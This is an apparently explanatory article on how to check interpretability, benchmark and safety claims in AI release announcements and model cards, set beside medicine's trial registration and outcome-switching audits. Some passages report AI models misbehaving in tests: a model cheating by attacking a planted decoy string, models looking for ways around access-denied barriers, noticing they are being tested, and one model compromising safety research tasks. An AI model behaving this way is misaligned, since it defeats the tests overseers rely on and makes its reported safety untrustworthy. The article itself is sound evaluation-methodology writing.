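# Verifying interpretability and safety claims made in AI model release announcements

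## Release announcements, model cards and what makes a claim checkable

A release announcement is the text, usually a blog post or press statement, in which a developer presents a new artificial intelligence model to the public. Most such models today are large language models, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. An announcement may claim that the model matches its rivals, that it is safe to deploy or, more rarely, that people can look inside it to see why it produced an answer and adjust its behaviour directly. Verifying such a claim means finding the evidence, which is usually in another document, and judging whether it supports the claim as worded.

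### What a developer publishes

Alongside the announcement, large developers publish a model card or system card, which describes the model and reports its evaluations. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says that a model card covers one model, while a system card covers a whole product, often several models working together, and the conditions of its use. In practice, the name mostly depends on the developer, with OpenAI and Anthropic publishing system cards and Google publishing model cards. Some developers add a technical report, a longer document that Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens to an academic paper. Google DeepMind also publishes its full safety evaluation results in separate safety reports and only summarises them in the cards.

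Developers write their own release announcements and model or system cards, though outsiders sometimes supply results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, includes tests run with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems.

A developer can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, as Guide Labs did for the model presented in *Steerling-8B* (2026). It can also sell access and keep the weights, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Anyone with the weights can measure what happens inside the model, while a paying customer can only send inputs and read outputs. The customer also may not be using the version that produced the published scores. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, gives the company's cybersecurity and protein design figures for Mythos 5.2, a related model whose cybersecurity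 abilities security teams must apply to use.

### Where model cards came from

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. Until then, developers had mostly compared models by a single score on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). A single average can hide that a system works well for one group and badly for another. The proposed card had nine sections, including intended use, training data and evaluation data, and the paper gave example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

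Each of those systems did one job, but a general-purpose language model does thousands, and its score on any of them depends on how the tester phrases the request. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out that the original model card template does not require developers to tie each ability to a particular test, prompt and scoring rule, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

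Developers filled in the model card template very unevenly. NTIA noted that Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source, but described LLaMA 2's only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. Some cards also came late. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google's already released Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no card a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming".

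The 2019 model card format was meant to take a page or two. Today's cards are far longer, and the one for Anthropic's Claude 4 runs to 124 pages (Samadi, 2026, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). OpenAI's Astra card describes the training data in general terms and the controls on the company's own use of the model. It then reports tests of the model's handling of harmful requests, resistance to attempts to trick it, medical answers, factual errors and alignment, which roughly means whether the model does what its developer and users intend and stays within the limits they set.

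Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because a misconfiguration had affected the original runs. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after issuing it, changing "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and correcting the stated setting at which the model did best on one test. Anyone checking a result should therefore record the date of the version it came from.

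### How a hedge gets lost

Samadi compared eight release documents from four developers and found that the developers repeatedly condensed test results into scorecards and threshold statements, which they then used to support a conclusion that the release was acceptable. For example, OpenAI rated the overall risk of its GPT-4o model "medium" because one of the areas it had tested, persuasion, came out at medium, and readers remember that rating without the test behind it.

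A reader can trace one claim about GPT-6 Astra upwards through four layers of text, starting with the experiments in the body of the model card. For one experiment, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string. It then planted a second string in the surrounding test machinery, where taking it would be cheating. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings. In a different test, Astra looked for a way around a barrier, such as an access-denied error, in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

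In the card's opening summary, OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and refers the reader to the limits of the tests, including evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate web page, repeats this paragraph but omits the sentence about the tests' limits. The launch text posted on the company's forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world".

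That last step drops a qualification and also goes beyond what the card tested. The card's tests of obeying restrictions, deceiving users and conduct in simulated workplaces compare Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier models, so they cannot support a ranking of the world's models.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of its earlier Opus 4.8, and cited the section of the model card containing the result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, highlights tests by a UK government institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this finding in the card, but under a reassuring headline, so someone who read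 only the headlines would have missed it. The reviewers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

### Four kinds of claim

An interpretability claim is that people can understand from a model's internals why it produced an output. Guide Labs, for example, writes that Steerling-8B can trace any token it generates (a word or piece of a word) to concepts a human can understand. A steerability claim is that someone can change the model's behaviour by editing those internals while it runs. A developer might write that turning down the concept "medical advice" stops the model from giving any. A claim of benchmark parity is that the model does as well as named others on standard tests, as in "our model equals rivals that cost ten times as much to train". A safety claim is that the model, together with its safeguards, will not cause or enable serious harm in the use the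 developer is releasing it for. A developer might write, "we tested the model for help with biological weapons and judged the remaining risk acceptable".

Different kinds of claims need different evidence. A high benchmark score is not evidence that anyone understands the model, and a correct account of a model's internals may show that the model is unsafe.

### Five conditions for a checkable claim

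A claim is checkable when it is precise enough, and comes with enough disclosed evidence, that an outsider could discover if it were false. Whether a claim is checkable does not settle whether it is true. Checkability depends on five conditions, and the two Astra claims, the slogan and the decoy result, show how much it can vary between claims about the same model.

A checkable claim is precise. It specifies the model version, the task, the measurement and the comparator, meaning the model or method used for comparison. "Most aligned in the world" doesn't specify which rivals OpenAI had in mind or what it measured. The decoy result specifies the model version (Astra at maximum reasoning effort), the task (the hardest ExploitGym problems), the measurement (the share of runs in which the model attacked the decoy) and the comparator (GPT-5.6 Sol).

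A checkable claim has a falsifier, a result that would have shown it to be wrong. If Astra had attacked the decoy as often as Sol did, the claim of improvement on that test would have failed. It is hard to think of any single finding that would oblige OpenAI to withdraw the slogan.

A claim is easier to check if the developer chose the test for it before seeing the results. A developer that runs many tests and then picks which to report can nearly always find a flattering one. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. OpenAI states that it built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have trained on them. But this doesn't show how many other tests the company ran,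 or which one it had meant to rely on. A dated plan, deposited before the results came in, would show both.

To check a claim, a reader needs to know the prompts, tools, sampling settings, compute budget and scoring code used in the test. Developers often leave some of these out. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their own reporting form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had no metric to enter for six of its eleven capability benchmarks. Missing details can also make scores look comparable when they aren't. The table for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one cybersecurity benchmark, but according to a footnote, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the fifteen-point gap doesn't measure a difference in ability between the models.

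Disclosure doesn't make a claim checkable unless someone else can get the model and materials needed to rerun the test. According to Simula, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 card, because they depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. To repeat the decoy test, an outsider would likewise need the altered problems and a copy of Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

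The conditions are matters of degree, and a claim can meet four and fail the fifth. The decoy result is precise and easy to falsify, but most readers have to trust OpenAI's report of the measurement.

Reproduction repeats a test with the same model, questions and scoring code. It catches mistakes in the original work, such as the misconfiguration that spoiled Astra's first health scores. Replication tests the same claim with new materials, for example fresh questions on the same subject or a different way of measuring whether the model stays within a limit. A benchmark score can reproduce exactly and still fail to replicate because the original questions were in the model's training data. For claims about a model's internals, both reproduction and replication usually require the weights.

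### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which successive layers of the network transform. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce next. The hidden state contains a lot of information in a form not designed for people to read, and researchers have several methods for extracting it.

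A linear probe is the simplest method. To test whether a model's hidden states encode that a text is in French, a researcher collects hidden states from French and non-French passages and trains a small classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state and outputs yes or no. If the classifier is accurate on new passages, the hidden states contain that information. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model can ignore a feature altogether even when a probe detects it with perfect accuracy.

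A probe can detect only what the researcher chose to look for, while a sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct a trained model's hidden states from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers name each feature by looking at which texts activate it, and have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these features in its computation. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points yield different features, and that random autoencoders match fully trained ones on some standard measures. They work for Guide Labs, which offers a competing approach, but other researchers ran the experiments they cite.

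That competing approach is the concept bottleneck. Probes and autoencoders examine a model after training, whereas a bottleneck is part of the model from the start: a layer that forces predictions through a set of named concepts. In the original design the network first estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. No fixed list can cover everything a language model needs, so versions for text generation add concepts without labels and a residual pathway, which carries whatever is left over. When the final step is a plain sum, the score of a possible next token *y* splits exactly:

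score(*y*) = contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept *n* + residual

Suppose the token "goal" scores 6.0, with 3.5 from the concept "football", 1.5 from "match reports" and 1.0 from the residual. Deleting "football" at this last step lowers the score to 2.5, which can be predicted by subtraction without an experiment. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the labels are right. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, a concept labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. The contributions would still add up exactly to the score, but the label would mislead readers.

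### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026 and published the weights and code to run it. The model is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters, or learned numbers. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model of this type fills in a block of hidden positions together and then moves on to the next block. To train it, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to restore them. This training also lets a researcher blank out a word of the prompt and see how the output changes without giving the model a kind of input it was not trained on.

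A concept bottleneck between the main network and the final scoring step divides the hidden state into about 33,000 labelled "known" concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model found itself, and a residual pathway. The known concepts come from Atlas, a system that Madsen and colleagues used to condense hundreds of millions of free-form tags into a list of concepts and then label more than a trillion tokens of text. Because the discovered concepts had no such labels in training, a prediction made through concepts may not use any that a person can understand. The design also doesn't make the layers before the bottleneck interpretable. In the technical paper, the team writes that it does not claim the entire model is human-understandable, but Guide Labs wrote in the announcement that the model "can explain every token it produces".

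## Turning an announcement into testable claims

A checker cannot test Guide Labs' statement that its model "can explain every token it produces" as written, because Guide Labs does not define "explain" in that sentence. Before looking for evidence, the checker has to turn such statements into claims that a particular result could contradict.

### The procedure

1. Copy each factual sentence word for word, with its date, and leave out background and statements of purpose. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, had language models do this for 872 machine-learning papers. The models went through the abstracts and introductions sentence by sentence and kept 10,641 that presented an original finding or result central to the paper. Split any sentence that makes several claims. Guide Labs' opening sentence about Steerling-8B makes four: that the model is the first of its kind, and that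 it traces tokens to the prompt, to concepts and to training data.

2. Name the quantity, the comparator, the conditions and the threshold, and write "not stated" where one is missing. The same number can stand for different quantities. In the announcement, 84% is the share of token-level contribution that comes from the concept module. Two days later, in Nguyen's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (2026), 84% is the share of text quality that the model keeps when someone steers it. The conditions include the exact model, which academic writers often drop: *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, puts the share with conclusions about "AI" in general at 52.5%.

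3. Write the falsifier before reading the evidence. Afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the published results already pass. If no result would count against the sentence, record it as a slogan and go on to the next.

4. Find the evidence offered, in the announcement and in the documents it links to, and note the date of each. Keep later evidence in a separate column, since readers of the announcement did not have it. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, gives little or no credit for work that a developer may have done but did not report, and partial credit where the developer explains what it withheld and why.

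5. Grade that evidence as controlled, confounded or absent. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used these grades for claims that a new component improves a model, and found controlled evidence for 19 of 73. A controlled comparison runs the model with and without the component, at the same size and on the same data and number of tokens. A confounded comparison changes other things at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. "Absent" means that there is no comparison at all, though the claim may still be true.

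The grade describes the evidence, so a checker should record separately how clearly the developer worded the claim. A developer can make a vague claim even when the experiment behind it is good, or a precise claim based on tests that no outsider has seen.

Guide Labs wrote, for example, that Steerling-8B allows alignment through concept control, "replacing thousands of safety training examples with explicit concept-level steering". A sensible test would measure how often the steered model gives harmful answers to harmful requests, and compare that rate with the rate for a copy of Steerling-8B fine-tuned, or trained further, on a stated number of safety examples. The test should specify the requests, the strength of the steering and the method of judging answers. To meet the threshold, the steered model should give no more harmful answers than the fine-tuned copy and refuse no more harmless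 requests. The claim fails if the fine-tuned copy does clearly better on either count.

The announcement contains no such test. *Alignment Without Retraining*, a Guide Labs post of 19 March 2026, reports that concept control cut Steerling-8B's harmful outputs from 80% to 29% on prompts from the WildGuard dataset. It says this exceeded the effect of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but Guide Labs fine-tuned a different model, LLaMA-8B, so the comparison is confounded. The drop from 80% to 29% is a controlled result that supports the narrower claim that concept control makes Steerling-8B less harmful on these prompts.

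### "First", "competitive" and "any token"

A claim to be first fails if one earlier model did the same thing, so the result of a check depends on how the developer defines "the same thing". Guide Labs used three definitions in one announcement. In the title, it calls Steerling-8B the first "inherently interpretable" language model. In the opening sentence, it calls Steerling-8B the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its prompt, to concepts and to training data. In the overview, it describes the novelty as a language model doing this "at the 8-billion-parameter scale". The claim in the title is the easiest to refute and the one in the overview is the hardest, so a checker should record the three claims separately.

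The developer's own technical writing is a good place to look for earlier work on the same idea. Madsen and colleagues credit concept bottleneck models to a 2020 paper and a version for generative models to a 2024 paper. Guide Labs therefore did not introduce the central idea with Steerling-8B, though it may have been the first to build a language model of this size on it.

Guide Labs used "competitive" and "within range" in the announcement without giving a margin, so readers could not tell which results would have counted as out of range. In June 2026, Madsen and colleagues published scores on seven benchmarks for Steerling-8B and six comparable models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, and the other models averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Steerling-8B passes against two of the six if a shortfall of up to five points counts as "within range", and against four if the limit is ten points.

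"Outperforms" is more precise, but a model can outperform others on average because of a single test. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined claims of "state of the art", meaning better than all existing models, on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one property that readers would assume, such as a meaningful margin, consistency across tasks or a lead that survives removing one dataset.

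Guide Labs' claim that Steerling-8B outperforms LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B on overall average depends on one benchmark. In the June table, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, against 48.2 for LLaMA2 and 49.3 for DeepSeek. But it scored 44.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where LLaMA2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B has the lowest average of the three, at 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. The claim is true of the overall average, but a fairer version would be that Steerling-8B is much better at school mathematics and slightly worse on the other six tests taken together.

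The claim that the model "can trace any token" is universal, so one token it cannot trace would refute it. The word "trace" covers three operations. Tracing to the prompt means estimating how much each input word affected the output, and tracing to concepts means splitting a token's score into parts that add up to it. The third is tracing to training data, and Guide Labs wrote in the announcement that it could show the data that "drove the output". The method it described in March searches 11 billion chunks of training text for passages similar in meaning to the output. A similar passage need not have caused the output. One example in the March post pairs the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with a passage about Abraham Lincoln. To show that particular documents drove an output, someone would have to train the model without them and see whether the output changed.

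### Charts and chosen demonstrations

Guide Labs' announcement presented its benchmark results as charts, without a table of scores. When a claim is based on a chart, a checker should write down the values as accurately as the axes allow, mark them as estimates and ask the developer for the exact numbers. A phrase such as "small effect" needs a threshold in a caption just as it does in the text.

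The announcement also has an interactive panel where visitors pick a prepared example and click on part of the output to see its concepts and sources. A prepared example shows that something can happen. To test how often it happens, the checker has to restate the claim as a rate, such as the share of randomly drawn outputs for which readers find the listed concepts relevant.

Nguyen did something similar for steering two days after the announcement. He steered the model towards 100 concepts on 20 prompts each and had another language model score the 2,000 results. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the score for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. This is far better evidence than a demonstration, but the published table compares steering only with no steering, so readers can't tell whether asking for the concept in the prompt would have worked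 as well.

### The Steerling-8B announcement, claim by claim

The table applies the five steps to nine claims from the announcement. "Partly" means someone with the released weights could attempt the test but would have to guess some of the details.

| Claim | Falsifier | Evidence in the announcement | Testable from the announcement alone? | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inherently interpretable language model | An earlier language model that meets the same definition | Absent | No: no definition | None promised |
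| Traces any token to the prompt | A token for which blanking the top-ranked prompt words matters no more than blanking random ones | Absent: prepared examples only | Partly: no formula for ranking the words | Formula in a post of December 2025 |
| Traces any token to concepts a human can understand | A token whose listed concepts make no sense to readers | Absent: prepared examples only | Partly: no rule for what counts as understandable | Post of 27 February rates concept labels |
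| Traces any token to its training data | An output that stays the same after retraining without the documents named | Absent: prepared examples only | No: needs the training data and code | Promised; post of 19 March finds similar text |
| Performs within range of models trained on 2–7 times more data | A shortfall larger than a margin fixed in advance | Confounded: charts comparing whole models | No: no margin | Scores in June 2026 |
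| Concept control replaces thousands of safety training examples | A fine-tuned copy of the same model that does clearly better | Absent | No: no measure or number of examples | Promised; post of 19 March is confounded |
| Over 84% of token-level contribution comes from the concept module | A share of 84% or less on the same text | Absent: one measurement, no comparison | Partly: no formula, text not identified | Technical report promised |
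| Removing the residual has only a small effect on several tasks | A loss larger than a margin fixed in advance | Controlled: same model with and without the residual | Partly: "small" has no number | Technical report promised |
| Detects known concepts with 96.2% AUC | A lower AUC on the same passages | Absent: one measurement, no comparison | Partly: passages not identified | Scoring method outlined in December 2025 |

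No claim in the table is fully testable from the announcement alone. Even the two percentages, which look the most exact, each lack a detail that a tester would need. Guide Labs did not give the formula for its 84% figure in the announcement, and the result depends on how the formula treats negative contributions to a token's score. If the concepts add 7 to a score and the residual subtracts 1, for a total of 6, the concepts' share is 117% of the final score, or 88% if the tester ignores the signs and adds up the sizes. A correct 84% would still include the unlabelled discovered concepts.

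AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a passage that contains a concept than to one that doesn't, and random guessing would get 50%. To compute it, a tester needs passages known to lack the concept. But *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports that the training labels record only which concepts are present and treat all others as "unknown". To reproduce the 96.2%, a reader would have to know how Guide Labs chose its negative examples.

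Guide Labs promised posts "in the coming weeks" with quantitative evaluations of the capabilities it had listed, and several followed within a month. These posts did not always test the claim as the company had first worded it. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), for example, used a language model to rate the concept labels for qualities such as crispness and usefulness, although the claim was about what humans can understand.

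On its page for the Steerling software package, the company promised a technical report "in a few months" and said the release did not include training code. Outsiders could still run the model and edit its concepts, and by March *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) had reported an independent test of such edits.

### How often wording outruns results

Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, measured spin in 423 medical AI studies published in 2023, which they found through three medical databases. They defined spin as distorting findings so that a tool looks more beneficial than it is. One reviewer read the abstracts, results and discussions for spin, and a second repeated the work where the first was unsure.

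| Feature | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statements in the body, such as "clearly shows" | 300 | 71% |
| Abstract conclusions that focus selectively on significant results | 236 | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract, such as "might" or "very", that suggest stronger findings than warranted | 203 | 48% |
| AI described as superior to the comparator | 149 | 35% |
| Recommendations for clinical practice without external validation in the same study | 101 | 24% |
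| Leading words in the title | 38 | 9% |

Some of these shares count wording that may be justified. An AI tool may be superior to its comparator, and "clearly shows" may be fair when the result is clear. The shares for selective conclusions and unvalidated recommendations are better evidence of a fault, because the coders compared that wording with what the study had found or done.

The percentages do not transfer to company announcements, because Yuan and Tan studied journal articles, while an announcement promotes a product and usually gets no outside review. University press releases are a closer parallel. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them. Among the releases they could assess on each point, 40%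 gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and 36% went further in applying animal or laboratory results to humans.

In the same study, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the press release did, compared with 18% when it did not. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage.

Evidence about companies is thinner. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 medical devices with the US regulator's clearance summaries. For 15 devices (12.6%), the marketing advertised AI or used related terms, but the summaries did not mention AI capabilities. Another 8 (6.7%) hinted at AI with words such as "smart". Both rates are lower than those for press releases, but Clark and colleagues checked only whether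 a device was advertised as using AI, not how well it worked. They could also compare the marketing with a regulator's document, whereas someone checking a claim like "inherently interpretable" has no such document.

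## What medicine learned from trial registration and reporting checklists

Trial registration gives medicine a public record, dated before the results, of what researchers planned to measure. Researchers have compared these records with the published results of thousands of trials and found that the two often differ. Someone checking a claim that an AI model is "inherently interpretable" has no such record.

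### How a registry, a protocol and CONSORT fit together

A trial of a new drug may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure, pain and side effects, each at several points in time. Before the trial starts, the researchers name one or two primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the drug worked, and list the others as secondary. If they chose the primary outcomes after seeing the results, they could pick whichever ones made the drug look best.

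A trial's protocol is its full plan, which researchers may publish before the trial, publish later or keep private. Before enrolling the first patient, they enter a shorter version in a public database called a registry, including the outcomes they will measure. Entries are dated, and anyone can look up earlier versions on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for the paper that reports the results. A reader can compare the outcomes in the protocol or registry with those in the paper, and expect an explanation for any that changed.

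Two large trial registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000 (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*). In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made advance registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. US and European Union law also requires researchers to register many trials.

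*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of the CONSORT checklist, which dates from 1996 and now has 30 items. Authors must give the registry, the trial's number and the date of registration. They must also say where readers can find the protocol and, since the 2025 version, the statistical analysis plan, which fixes the calculations in advance. Under a new item on data sharing, authors should say where and how others can get the statistical code and the data on individual participants, with identities removed.

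Authors must specify what variable each planned outcome measures, how it is expressed, how it is combined across patients, and when it is measured. For a blood pressure drug, these might be systolic pressure, the change since the start of the trial, the average for each group, and 12 weeks. A researcher who registered only "blood pressure" could report the reading at six months, or the share of patients below some threshold, and still claim to have followed the plan.

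This freedom can change a trial's conclusion about a treatment. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 when they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the choice of definition could determine whether the trial found a significant difference in bleeding.

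CONSORT allows changes of plan, but authors must report important changes made after the trial began, with the reason, and must mark additional analyses as planned or post hoc. They must also give a result for every primary and secondary outcome, with the size of the effect and its precision, so they cannot quietly drop a disappointing one. But Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT to grade a trial's quality, because the report of a badly designed trial could satisfy every item by describing the trial accurately.

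### Forms of outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those planned, without saying so. Researchers can leave out a planned outcome (omission), add a new one (addition), raise a secondary outcome to primary (promotion) or lower a primary one to secondary (demotion). Some audits also count measuring an outcome at a different time than planned.

The table shows how often each form affected primary outcomes in two samples. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) covers 285 randomised trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* covers 124 non-randomised studies comparing people who received a treatment with people who did not. All 124 were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov within a month of the study's start.

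| Form | What the researchers did | Gastroenterology trials | Cohort studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a planned primary outcome | 21 (7%) | 32 (26%) |
| Addition | Introduced a new primary outcome | 4 (1%) | 25 (20%) |
| Promotion | Reported a planned secondary outcome as primary | 13 (5%) | 2 (2%) |
| Demotion | Reported a planned primary outcome as secondary | 6 (2%) | 32 (26%) |
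| Changed timing | Measured a primary outcome at a different time | 32 (11%) | Not listed separately |
| Any of these | | 76 (27%) | 60 (48%) |

Some of the difference between the columns comes from the coding. *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, an earlier version of the cohort analysis by Song, Jespersen and colleagues, found that 15 of 29 new primary outcomes differed from the registered ones in their time point. The gastroenterology reviewers would probably have counted some of those as changes in timing.

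One paper can combine several forms. The TARG Meta-Research Group gives the example of a trial of focused ultrasound for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, a measure of safety, and a tremor score was secondary. In the published paper, the primary outcome was instead the improvement in hand tremor after three months, a measure of benefit.

### COMPare

The most detailed audit is *COMPare*, a project based at the University of Oxford. It checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. For each trial, a researcher listed the outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was public, from the registry entry, then searched the paper for each one. A second researcher checked the work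 and a senior academic repeated it. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and reported 55% of their 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without saying they were new. The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each of these trials.

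| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

A single missing secondary outcome was enough to put a trial in the 87%, and the conclusion about the treatment may not have depended on that outcome. It is more worrying that 13 trials (19%) did not report a primary outcome at all. The *New England Journal* refused every letter but had the best record on primary outcomes.

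*Annals* and the *BMJ* posted the letters online without delay. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, although it gives readers only two weeks to send one. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial, and no other journal corrected any trial's outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues put their coding sheets online for anyone to challenge, and learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded. They had also added two outcomes to their own study after planning it, and declared both in the paper.

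### What the journals objected to

The editors of *Annals* argued that a plan made at the start of a trial can turn out to be a poor one, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also said registry entries were often outdated, vague or erroneous, and preferred to rely on protocols. Replying in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, Goldacre (2016) agreed that researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, but complained that they had not told readers. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol. The journal had stated that one trial's protocol was available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

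Goldacre has the better argument on declaring changes, since a sentence in the paper would have been enough. The editors' point about vague registrations is stronger. One trial registered "glycaemic control" as its primary outcome, which the COMPare team took to mean HbA1c, a common blood test for diabetes. In the paper, HbA1c was a secondary outcome and did not change significantly. The primary outcomes were fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, and both changed significantly. The editors said the researchers had defined glycaemic control differently from COMPare. Goldacre found HbA1c the more credible reading, but the registry entry alone doesn't show which measure the researchers originally intended. Vague entries are common. Only 30 of the 124 cohort studies had a registered primary outcome complete in all four respects.

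The *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that it had no space for every secondary outcome, but its papers in the sample contained an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes each. It also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and protocol, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. The journal was listed as an endorser of CONSORT but denied ever having required authors to comply with it. *JAMA*'s editors found the team's letters repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were at fault. The team included full details in its later letters, but *JAMA* rejected those too.

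Twenty research teams replied to the published letters. In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Goldacre and his colleagues were parties to the dispute, so readers should look at the replies, which are public. One team, which had run a blood pressure trial, said it had settled its outcomes before anyone "unblinded" the data (before the researchers knew which patients had received which drug). A change made at that stage is much less suspicious, because the researchers cannot yet tell which outcome favours the treatment. But readers cannot know when a change was made unless the paper reports it, as CONSORT requires.

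### Whether switches favour good news

Prieto and colleagues stress that a discrepancy does not by itself prove bias. If researchers switched outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, the switches would sometimes make the treatment look better and sometimes worse.

*Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials from high-impact journals. Only 147 were registered before they ended with a clear primary outcome. The registered and published primary outcomes differed in 46 of those (31%). The researchers could determine the direction of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of these (83%) it favoured a statistically significant result.

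*Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* reports a similar, more recent finding. Of the 60 studies that switched outcomes, 57 made at least one switch that was not an omission, so the results were available. In 44 of those 57 (77%), the researchers had added or promoted a significant outcome or demoted a nonsignificant one. Only two of the 60 studies explained the switch.

An even split is only a rough baseline for these percentages. If most of a study's outcomes were significant, even an outcome added for innocent reasons would usually count as favouring significance. The missing cases also matter, because nobody can tell whether an omission favoured significance when the result is unpublished. Still, two teams working on different kinds of study found a large imbalance in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

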